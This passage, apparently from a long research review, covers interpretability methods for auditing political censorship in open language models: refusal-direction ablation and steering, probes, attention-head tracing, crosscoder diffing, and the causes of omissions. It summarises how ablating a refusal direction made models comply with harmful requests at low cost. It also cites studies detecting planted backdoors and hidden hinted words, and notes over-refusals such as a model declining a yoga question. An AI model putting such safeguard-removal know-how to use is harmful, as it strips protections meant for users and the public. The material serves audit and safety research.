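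The auditor measures how far an activation h lies along this direction by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. This score, written h·v, is 7.2 for the refused average and 2.2 for the answered average.

Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − a(h·v)v

Here a is the strength of the ablation. If a new prompt gives h = (5, 5), its score is 7. With a = 1, h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the score becomes 0. Ablation doesn't change the part of h at right angles to v, and the model continues computing from h′.

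Only a strength of 1 removes the direction exactly. At strength 2, h′ is (−3.4, −6.2) and the score is −7, as far below zero as it was originally above. At strength 8, the score would be −49, far outside the range of either group. High strengths therefore push the model strongly in the opposite direction, although researchers often still call this removal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, which gave a candidate direction at each layer for each of several positions in the text. They then tested the candidates on other prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least side effect.

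Ablating the refusal direction at strength 1 in every layer made the models comply with many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues also built the ablation permanently into the weights, which cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% under Meta's default system prompt. An auditor who kept the default prompt could wrongly conclude that the ablation had mostly failed. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families, so removing refusals does not necessarily make a model more truthful.

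The direction may represent harm or danger instead of refusal, as the researchers acknowledge, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether they were harmful, which fits the definition better.

Political audits have a similar problem. If every refused prompt is about China and every answered prompt is about something else, v will partly represent China. The auditor can reduce this by including ordinary questions about China among the answered prompts. García-Ferrero and colleagues did so in one of their datasets, which has 579 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 562 general questions about the country.

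### One direction or several?

Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 for groups of perpendicular directions in which any mixture also controls refusal. It found groups of up to five in every model tested. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A trick prompt can stop a model from refusing while its activations still mark the request as harmful.

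In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. The kinds included hate speech, requests with missing details and requests the model cannot carry out, but not political censorship specifically. They compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most of the cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

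Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse far more often, including when the request was harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Ablation was more selective. In Gemma, ablating any single direction stopped at most 14.1% of refusals across all the kinds, but ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81.1%.

Geometry may explain part of this contrast. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating one leaves the other with √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of its length. But adding a large amount of one also moves the activation half as far along the other. An auditor who ablates a direction computed from requests for bomb instructions may therefore leave most political refusals in place. The auditor should compute a direction from political refusals before concluding that ablation doesn't work.

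A single direction can be spread across many numbers, just as (0.6, 0.8) is spread across two. García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore offer a weaker argument against a single direction when they take the spread in the direction they computed for a Qwen model as a sign that refusal is more complex. The ten largest numbers in that direction make up only 1.9% of the total.

### Steering political censorship

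*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) measures activations from a neutral point instead of from zero, using the average for prompts that a model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers. This avoids the problem in the example above, where ablation at strength 1 sets the score to 0 even though answered prompts average 2.2. Moving Qwen2.5-7B's activations to the answering side of the neutral point cut its average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests from 91% to 6%.

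They then tested three of DeepSeek's distilled models, all based on Qwen, on 1,455 prompts about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 513 harmful prompts.

| Distilled model | Refused, harmful prompts | Refused, sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| 7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| 32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

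All three models refused sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. In another 33% to 44% of replies to sensitive prompts, depending on the model, they skipped the reasoning without using a stock refusal phrase. These replies often followed the government's position.

These refusal rates are far higher than the 0.3% or less that Naseh and colleagues found in distilled models. The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap, because one of the two collections contains questions picked after an earlier Qwen model had refused them. The chat template may also matter, because Cyberey and Evans used one that let the models skip their reasoning, whereas DeepSeek recommends one that makes them start reasoning.

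These models write one line break after the marker that opens their reasoning if they are going to reason, and two if they are not. Cyberey and Evans used the difference between the probabilities of these two outputs to compute a direction for skipping the reasoning. When they steered the 7B model away from it, the model reasoned normally and gave government censorship as one reason Tiananmen is a taboo subject.

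The Taiwan example is harder to interpret. The unsteered model upheld the One-China principle. With moderate steering it acknowledged that the question was complex, and with strong steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. Because the answer changed with the strength of the steering, an auditor can't treat any of the three positions as the model's real view.

García-Ferrero and colleagues steered a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B. On 340 prompts about Chinese politics, the share of answers counted as refusals fell from 92.35% to 23.82%. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests, but its score on engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%. They counted evasion and official narratives as refusals, so the drop reflects more than the loss of stock apologies. They did not measure whether the new answers were accurate.

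The same method was less selective in two models with four billion parameters. Political refusals fell to about a third of prompts, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% in one model and from 99% to 55% in the other. The researchers suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways. An auditor should include harmful requests in the test. If refusals of those requests also fall, the intervention has weakened refusal in general, not just political censorship.

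### Why a perfect probe can mean nothing

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Usually a training program chooses the weights from labelled examples. In the two-number example, v could serve as the weights, with a cut-off of 4.7, halfway between the two averages. The new prompt scores 7, so the probe would classify it with the refused prompts.

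Frank trained probes on 48 prompts, 24 on politically sensitive Chinese topics and 24 matched controls, in nine open-weight models. The probes classified every prompt correctly at every layer tested. Probes that Frank trained to separate food from technology, science from history, and geography from music also reached 100% accuracy in Qwen3-8B, so perfect accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models have a special representation of political sensitivity.

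Frank then randomly shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels and trained new probes. These also reached 100% accuracy from the third layer of Qwen3-8B onwards.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels for 48 prompts, so its accuracy on those training prompts shows only that it had enough weights to memorise the labels. On a flat surface, a straight line can separate three points however someone labels them, unless the points lie in a row. With four points, some labellings are impossible. The limit is always one more than the number of dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions it is 4,097 points.

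### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

Memorising labels doesn't help a probe classify new prompts. Frank's prompt set covers six topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID-19. Frank trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each topic was the test topic once. To succeed, the probe has to find something that sensitive prompts on different topics have in common.

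Average probe accuracy across eight models ranged from 93.8% for a distilled DeepSeek model to 100% for GLM-Z1 and two Qwen3.5 models. In a similar test on unseen prompts, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so high accuracy on this kind of test is informative.

The figures are somewhat inflated because Frank reports the layer that scored best on the test itself. When accuracy is averaged over a range of middle layers fixed in advance, it falls from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4-mini, but changes little for the other six models. Some topics had only a few test prompts, so one error could change a topic's score considerably.

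A more serious problem is that the probe may only recognise China as a subject. All the sensitive prompts concern China, and the controls are about subjects unconnected with the Chinese Communist Party. If few of the controls mention China, such a probe would also pass. An auditor could check this by testing the probe on questions about Chinese rivers or cooking, which it should not classify as sensitive.

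Even if a probe detects political sensitivity, that does not show that the model censors. A model may need to distinguish sensitive questions in order to censor them, but it can also distinguish them and answer normally. Probes scored 99.0% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 94.8% on GLM-4, which answered most of the questions accurately in Chinese. Probes could also separate political prompts from controls in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, although it refused none of the political prompts in English.

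### What happened when Frank ablated the political direction

Ablation tests whether a direction affects what a model writes. Frank computed a political direction from the same 48 prompts and ablated it in Qwen3-8B, GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and a distilled DeepSeek model. Frank reports in the abstract that this "eliminates censorship and produces accurate factual output in most models tested".

The results for the three models other than Qwen3-8B are much more modest. Frank had people label 32 answers under each of three conditions. One condition ablated a safety direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

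| Label | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 (46.9%) | 17 (53.1%) | 14 (43.8%) |
| Partly factual | 5 (15.6%) | 7 (21.9%) | 11 (34.4%) |
| Evasive | 6 (18.8%) | 4 (12.5%) | 5 (15.6%) |
| Invented or empty | 5 (15.6%) | 4 (12.5%) | 2 (6.2%) |

Ablating the political direction increased the number of accurate answers by two, which could easily be due to chance. Four answers were still evasive, so the ablation did not eliminate the censorship. Only one of the 32 original answers falls outside the four categories, so the ablation could have removed at most one open refusal. Ablating the safety direction produced 25 answers that were at least partly factual, one more than ablating the political direction, so the table is no evidence that the political direction had a special role.

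Ablating the political direction in Qwen3-8B had a very different effect. The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. Of 96 answers, only 1% were accurate, while 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% went off topic and 19% were incoherent.

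Frank concludes that the political direction in Qwen3-8B also carries facts about the events, so removing it damages the model's knowledge of them. But the answers come from tests at strengths of 2 to 20, which all reverse the direction instead of just removing it, and Frank found that the text became less coherent at 20. Because the direction runs from the control topics to the sensitive ones, a strong push the other way could move the model towards the kinds of events in the controls. That might explain why Pearl Harbor appears in the answers, without any special link between censorship and knowledge. Repeating the test at strength 1, which only removes the direction, would help to separate these explanations.

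Sanchez's probability test on the version of Qwen3-8B before post-training suggests that the model had learned about Tiananmen, but an auditor who saw only these answers might conclude that it never had. Ablation can therefore stop a model from stating facts it has learned.

### Was the effect specific to politics?

Any large change to the activations might disrupt refusal, so Frank also ablated directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, each at six layers. In Qwen3-8B, none of these ablations changed the refusal rate by more than 2.8 percentage points from its 23.6% baseline. This is good evidence that disturbing the activations is not enough by itself to disrupt refusal.

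The political direction's effect on refusals depends on which prompts define it. A direction defined using only Tiananmen prompts cut refusals from about 100% to zero, but half of the prompts used to choose the intervention's strength were also in the test. A direction defined using prompts on eight topics cut refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. That drop is larger than any change from the control directions, but most refusals remained.

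Frank repeated the Tiananmen test with separate prompts to avoid the overlap, and reports that ablation still eliminated refusal. But Qwen3-8B refused none of the new test prompts even before ablation, so the repeat could not have shown a reduction. At two of the six layers, the model refused one of eight additional prompts only after ablation.

The other models also refused too few prompts for ablation to reduce refusals by much. Without ablation, GLM-4 refused 5 of 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini refused 3 and the DeepSeek model refused 2. Ablating the sentiment direction at one layer of Phi-4-mini raised its refusals from 3 to 7, an increase of 4, when the largest possible decrease was 3. To test whether ablation reduces refusal, an auditor should start with prompts that the model refuses consistently.

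### Are political and safety refusals separate?

If a model used the same direction for political censorship and for safety refusals, which decline harmful requests, the directions computed for each should have a cosine near 1. Frank compared them in five models, computing the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini, Yi-1.5-9B and the DeepSeek model, the cosines were close to zero, so the directions were nearly at right angles.

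GLM-4 was the exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in an early layer that fell to about zero in the late ones. But when Frank defined the political direction with a broader set of prompts, the early cosine was only 0.16, and its 95% interval included zero. The high value may therefore depend on the original 48 prompts.

Small sets of prompts can give badly wrong cosines. Yi's cosine was 0.83 with 8 pairs of safety prompts and 0.06 with 120. The higher value would have suggested that the model handled politics and safety in almost the same way. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

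A cosine near zero is weak evidence that two mechanisms are separate. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a value near zero is normal for unrelated directions. Two directions at right angles in one layer can also still affect the same refusal in a later layer.

Behavioural tests are more informative, but Frank's results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim. Frank reports that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removed political censorship despite the near-zero cosine, but 35% of the labelled answers from that ablation were still refusals, 23% were evasive and none was fully accurate. García-Ferrero and colleagues' small models lost many safety refusals along with their political ones, which is clearer evidence that the two can overlap in practice.

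Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, but refusals fell only from 5 to 4 of 48. The two models' political directions had a cosine similarity of 0.004. Because the models were trained separately, the 17th number in Qwen's activations need not correspond to the 17th in GLM's. A direction copied number by number would probably fail even if both models organised the topic in the same way, so these results give little support to Frank's conclusion that the models learned independent representations of political sensitivity. An auditor has to compute a new direction for each model.

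### Tracing refusal to attention heads

A direction describes a whole layer's activations but does not show which parts of the model produce it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for these parts among the attention heads, which carry information from one piece of the text to another (Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them). Frank proposes that a "gate" head in a middle layer responds to sensitive content and starts a signal towards refusal, and that "amplifier" heads in later layers strengthen this signal.

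The study used 120 matched pairs of political prompts for Qwen3-8B. One pair consists of a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year. In an interchange test, Frank ran the model on both prompts in a pair and swapped the activation of a single attention head between them.

Frank measures how improbable the model's own answer to the control question is. Suppose the answer about Berlin has an improbability score of 1 after the Berlin question and 3 after the Tiananmen question, a gap of 2. Frank then replaces one head's activation in the Tiananmen run with its activation from the Berlin run. If the score falls from 3 to 2.9, the swap has closed 5% of the gap, and this percentage is the head's necessity. To find the head's sufficiency, Frank puts its Tiananmen activation into the Berlin run and measures how much of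 the gap appears.

The best candidate for the gate in Qwen3-8B, head 17 in layer 17, had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. Frank compared its combined result with 10,000 versions in which the signs of the effects were randomly flipped, and none was as large. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small. Frank ran the interchange test on only ten heads, so one of the others could be a stronger gate.

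The measure also tests refusal only indirectly. Even an uncensored model would assign a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen, because the answer is about the wrong event. A head that only helps to identify the event could therefore have a positive necessity. Qwen3-8B openly refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, including all eight about Tiananmen, so open refusal can't explain the gap for most pairs.

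Frank set the gate head's output to zero and measured how strongly later heads favoured refusal words over the start of a normal answer. This refusal signal weakened in five of six later heads in Qwen3-8B, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. In a smaller check on 20 pairs in Qwen, zeroing the gate reduced the later signal by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. This supports the claim that some later heads depend on the gate, although most of the signal remained without it.

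### Small changes inside, almost none in the answers

Frank tested whether the gate changes what a model writes by intervening on different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and having people label 33 replies to safety prompts under each condition.

| Heads changed | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
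| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Changing the gate alone had almost no effect on refusals, and changing several heads within one layer had little effect. Refusals fell sharply only when Frank changed heads in several layers at once. In Gemma-2-2B, even changing all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. These refusals concerned safety, and Frank did not run a comparable test of the gate on Qwen3-8B's ordinary political answers. The study therefore does not show that changing the gate would make Qwen describe the Tiananmen killings.

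Changing the activations of a whole layer had a clearer effect. As Frank subtracted the political direction from Qwen3-8B at increasing strengths, the model went from refusing all eight Tiananmen prompts to refusing none. Language models judged whether the replacement answers were factual, and Frank treats those labels as exploratory.

Frank also checked whether a change in the internal signal predicts a change in the answer. Across 96 cases in Phi-4-mini, the two changes had a correlation of 0.43. But this came from differences between the interventions, because some weakened both the signal and refusal more than others. Within the same intervention, the correlation was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. So an auditor can't rely on a weaker internal signal instead of reading the answers.

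### What an auditor may infer

A model can recognize a topic as sensitive without having the missing facts. It could have learned that the words "Tiananmen Square" and "1989" in a prompt go with refusals without learning what happened. To check how much a probe depends on wording, an auditor can include questions about invented protests in Chinese cities. If the probe also classifies those as sensitive, it is probably responding to the kind of question and not to stored information about an event.

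A direction summarises the difference between two sets of prompts, and the auditor chooses its name. The auditor can test how much the direction depends on those particular prompts by recomputing it from random samples of them. Frank did this for the political direction. In Qwen3-8B, from layer 12 onwards, the recomputed directions had cosines above 0.95 with the original. In Phi-4-mini the cosines ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, so the direction depended much more on which prompts were sampled. A stable direction can still represent something other than what its name suggests, such as China as a subject.

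A successful intervention is stronger evidence, provided the auditor counts the facts the model states and not just its refusals. Suppose a model states 20% of the facts on a list without ablation, 65% with a political direction ablated at strength 1, and 22% with random directions ablated. If the auditor settled the method beforehand on other prompts, and the recovered facts include names and dates that were not in the questions, the model very probably had that information but left it out.

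Changing a refusal direction may get the model to state facts it had omitted, but this would not show that the direction was the only thing suppressing them. If the facts still don't appear, the model may nevertheless have learned them. The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer or direction, left other refusal directions in place, or damaged the model's recall. The next step is to try few-shot prompting or another method that doesn't directly edit the activations.

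## Can comparing two models' internals reveal an omission no one looked for?

An auditor needs prompts already sorted by topic to compute a refusal direction or train a probe, so both methods can only test a suspicion the auditor already has. In model diffing, the auditor instead runs two models on the same large collection of ordinary text and looks for activation patterns that only one of them has. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to reviewing a software update, where a programmer uses a "diff" program to find the 50 lines of code that changed rather than rereading a million.

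### Breaking activations into features

Raw activations are hard to compare because a model represents far more concepts than each activation has numbers, so every number is involved in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation while keeping nearly every f at zero. Suppose activations have two numbers and the list has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) and 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the second version because it needs only one feature. Ideally, each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as references to Hong Kong.

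A crosscoder learns one list of features for two models. Each feature has a single activity level but two directions, one for each model. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature:

relative norm = length in model A ÷ (length in model A + length in model B)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that almost only model A uses it.

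Standard crosscoders tend to miss these one-sided features, because training minimises the two models' combined error. A feature that cuts each model's error by 3 cuts the total by 6, so training favours it over one that cuts a single model's error by 5.

### Reserving space for differences

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, released in February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder to correct this bias. It divides the list into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. Training minimises

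loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖²

where a and b are the two models' activations for the same piece of text. The crosscoder builds â, its reconstruction of a, from A-only and shared features, and builds b̂ from B-only and shared features. (A small extra term revives features that have stopped responding to any text.) An A-only feature gets no credit for reducing model B's error, so training cannot turn it into a shared one.

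The two models may divide text differently. For example, one might keep "1989" whole while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment program extends the shorter piece until both contain the same text, then pairs the activations at the end of each. This worked on 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of these two models. Half of the text came from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. The list had 131,072 features, with about 200 active at a time. They reserved 5% of the list for each model. Collecting the activations took about a day on three high-end Nvidia processors, and training took another day on one. They then repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B.

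### From thousands of features to five

The features a crosscoder finds have no labels, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 described each one after reading the ten passages that activated it most. To test each description, Claude used it to try to pick out those ten passages when they were mixed with ten random ones. The description passed if at least 80% of the choices were right. Claude also flagged features that seemed related to harmful content or behaviour.

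| Stage | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Description passed the check | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 |
| Political features with clear steering effects | 4 | 1 |

The four Qwen features concern alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the status of Hong Kong, the status of Taiwan, and China's lending to poorer countries. The Llama feature concerns American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Most of the flagged features were not political. For example, 157 of Qwen's 251 were about violence, hacking or sexual content.

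The search needs no list of topics, but the flagging step used a list of concerns, which included "censorship or information filtering". A feature for an omission outside those concerns could go unnoticed. Jiralerspong and Bricken also expected to find political features, because the crawl by Rager and colleagues had already revealed censorship in a DeepSeek model. They had not known about the feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, so it is their best evidence that diffing can find an omission no one was looking for. However, anyone who asked the model for song lyrics would have noticed those refusals.

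### What steering showed

The researchers tested whether a feature affects behaviour by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it. At strength 1, the amount added equals the feature's highest natural level in the training text.

Qwen3-8B normally declines to explain the significance of June 4th, 1989. When steered at strength −1.5 on the party-alignment feature, it described protests for political reform and reports of civilian casualties after the military moved in. The question mentioned neither, so the answer is evidence of suppression. At strength +2, the model defended the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Claude rated the model's answers to 30 questions about China for pro-government alignment. The ratings rose and fell with the steering strength, and the answers stayed coherent. Steering for the same feature had almost no effect on Llama.

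These ratings measure political alignment, not how many relevant facts an answer includes. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature, and the researchers subtracted it at strength 0.8 while asking about China's population policies. The new answer mentioned an ageing population and an imbalance between the sexes, but still left out forced abortions and sterilisations. The DeepSeek result is not a fully independent replication, because that model is built on a Qwen model.

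The researchers chose the name "CCP alignment". Claude's description of the Qwen feature refers to "Chinese human rights issues, political dissent, and persecution of activists", because a description is based on the text that activates a feature, not on what the feature does. The feature may mark a question as sensitive, with later layers producing the refusal or the official account. If so, subtracting the feature would make the model treat the question as ordinary.

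Adding the American exceptionalism feature made Llama praise the United States even in answers about other countries. When asked to describe Italy, it called America a global superpower, but only at strength 5, which is far beyond the feature's natural range. Subtracting the feature had no clear effect, and Llama's unsteered answers were fairly balanced. The feature shows that Llama can produce this kind of text, but it is weak evidence that Llama's normal answers are biased and no evidence of an omission.

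Subtracting the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B attempt requests that it normally refuses, such as one for the lyrics of a Taylor Swift song. It invented the lyrics, so this doesn't show that the model had memorised the song. Adding the feature made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

### False alarms and missed features

For real models, nobody has a list of the true differences to check the results against. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them present only in model A's activations and 51 only in model B's. They counted a feature as recovering a concept if the cosine between the two directions was above 0.8.

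The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the list had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. It usually also produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts listed as exclusive or features that matched no concept. The paper plots these results as averages over five runs and does not state the exact rates. The researchers consider the extra false positives worthwhile because an auditor can test and discard a false lead but can't follow up a missed one. The test was fairly easy because model B's version of every shared concept was the same simple transformation of model A's, and real models are unlikely to match so neatly.

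False positives were common in the real comparison too. The crosscoder reserves 6,553 features for each model, and training fills them even if the models don't differ that much. Both exclusive sections contained features for hacking, violence and sexual content, although Llama and Qwen refused such requests in similar ways.

The researchers tried to measure exclusivity by translating each feature into the other model with a separately trained linear map, then steering both models. A feature scored 5, the maximum, if the two models' responses had nothing in common. All the political features scored 5, but so did a Llama feature for hiking trails and a Qwen feature for leap years, subjects both models can surely discuss. A score of 5 therefore shows only that a direction didn't translate, and the other model may still have the concept.

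A null test would show how many "exclusive" features appear when there is no real difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, treats two conditions as separated only if its crosscoder finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as a null run does. An auditor could train a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on two copies of the same model and count how many features Claude flags.

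Results also vary between runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five such crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the list for each model, one reserved 3% and one reserved 1%. A party-alignment feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, the lending feature in three, and Hong Kong and Taiwan in two each. Features for Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in only one. A feature that turns up in 40% of runs has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in three independent runs, so an auditor should train several crosscoders and combine the results.

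A standard crosscoder also found a broad feature for authoritarian governments and censorship, but it ranked 1,898th for exclusivity, so an auditor who read only the top thousand features would have missed it.

### Omissions that leave no difference

If both models avoid a topic in the same way, the crosscoder will probably represent the avoidance with shared features, and an auditor looking for differences won't examine those. An auditor comparing Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model built on it could miss the party-alignment feature for this reason, so the choice of reference model matters here too.

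The training text also limits what a crosscoder can find. The web pages came from FineWeb, an English-language collection, so a habit that appears only in Chinese, like GLM-Z1's refusals, might not get a feature. A small protest that the text hardly mentions is also unlikely to get one, because representing it would barely reduce the total error. If the audited model never learned about an event, the only trace might be a feature in the reference model's section, so auditors looking for omissions have reason to read that section too.

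As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many developers publish a base model, which has only had pretraining, alongside the chat model they made from it through post-training. Comparing the two should be easier than comparing unrelated models, because they divide text in the same way and share most of their internal structure. The comparison can reveal behaviors added in post-training, but not a gap that was already in the base model.

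*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that simple tools could often reveal the subject of narrow extra training. Crosscoders have been less successful. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that narrow training changes activations so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models' activations well. Its version adds a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations using only non-shared features.

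In tests on ten models with known planted behaviours, the method found a feature that controlled or clearly reflected the behaviour in all ten, while older crosscoders did so in at most six. In a null test on two identical copies of Llama, every relative norm for the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

One of the ten models, trained to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it, resembles a case of suppression. Steering didn't make the model reveal the word, but the passages that most activated one feature contained it. By default, Kassem and colleagues included the planted behaviour's training data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, in the crosscoder's text. They report that leaving this data out did not qualitatively change the results.

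Another approach trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a small model with a planted behaviour that appeared only when the prompt gave a certain year. At the main layer, the best feature scored 0.40 for isolating the behaviour, compared with 0.01 or less for a standard crosscoder. The scale runs to 1, but 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test because the scoring rule treated each feature as active in only 5% of the samples, while the trigger was present in 20%.

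In June 2026, a separate team, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, tested the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder on a Qwen model before and after it was trained to use software tools, in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*. Amplifying one exclusive feature raised the trained model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. But amplifying 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points, so the exclusive section had not captured the whole difference. An auditor who examines only exclusive features could also miss part of an omission.

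By August, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) had extended diffing to models that process images. It compares a language model's features with those of the version adapted for images. This comparison could help auditors study the steered descriptions of photographs that Yang and colleagues found.

Some diffing methods need no activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and had a language model summarise how the answers differed. This worked about as well as running the answers through a sparse autoencoder. Both methods detected that a retrained Qwen model gave harmful advice, but neither detected that a retrained Gemma model assumed its users were women, because the assumption never appeared in the answers. Another method, Diff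 Mining, compares the probabilities two models assign to possible next words. According to MATS, a research training programme, it needed no targeted questions to find more than a third of the biases planted in test models.

Kempf and colleagues warn that their results depend on the prompts. Few chatbot users ask about banned protests, so an auditor looking for political omissions would have to add questions about history and politics. These could cover many countries and periods, so the auditor would not have to name a suspected topic in advance.

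## Can an audit tell what caused the omission?

Comparing a model with its base version can show that an omission appeared after pretraining, but not why. A model might refuse to discuss the 1989 killings because its developer trained it to refuse, censors had removed the relevant web pages, it learned from another model's answers, or its safety training had a wider effect than intended. The cause affects who can fix the problem, since a company can delete training examples it wrote but can't restore pages a government removed from the web.

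### Four causes and what each predicts

A developer can cause an omission deliberately, by post-training the model on examples that refuse a topic or give an approved account of it. Censorship can also shape the pretraining text by removing critical pages, so that state media makes up more of what remains. A model can copy an omission from a teacher model if its developer trains it on the teacher's answers. Finally, safety training can affect more than it was meant to, so that a model trained not to help organise riots also avoids describing protests.

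| Cause | Across languages | Base and tuned versions | Related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate post-training | Strongest in the languages the examples covered | Only the tuned version omits the facts | Models built from the tuned weights tend to share it |
| Censored pretraining text | Strongest in the censored language | Both versions omit the facts | Models trained on the same text share it, whatever their developer's country |
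| Copied answers | Strongest in the languages of the copied answers | Usually only the tuned version omits the facts | The model repeats its teacher's omissions and perhaps its stock phrases |
| Safety training that spread | Follows the model's refusals of harmful requests | Only the tuned version omits the facts | Models with the same safety training share it |

Under three of the four causes, only the tuned version should omit the facts. Comparing the tuned and base versions can therefore suggest whether the pretraining text is the cause, but does little to distinguish the other three. Some developers add example conversations late in pretraining, so even a base model may have learned some refusals.

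Two tuned models with the same base can provide similar evidence. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on one base model, so they share their pretraining text. V3 censored far fewer of Naseh and colleagues' prompts than R1 did. They chose prompts that R1 had censored, which exaggerates the gap, but R1 also censored most newly written questions. Unless the host changed V3's answers, most of R1's censorship must come from later training.

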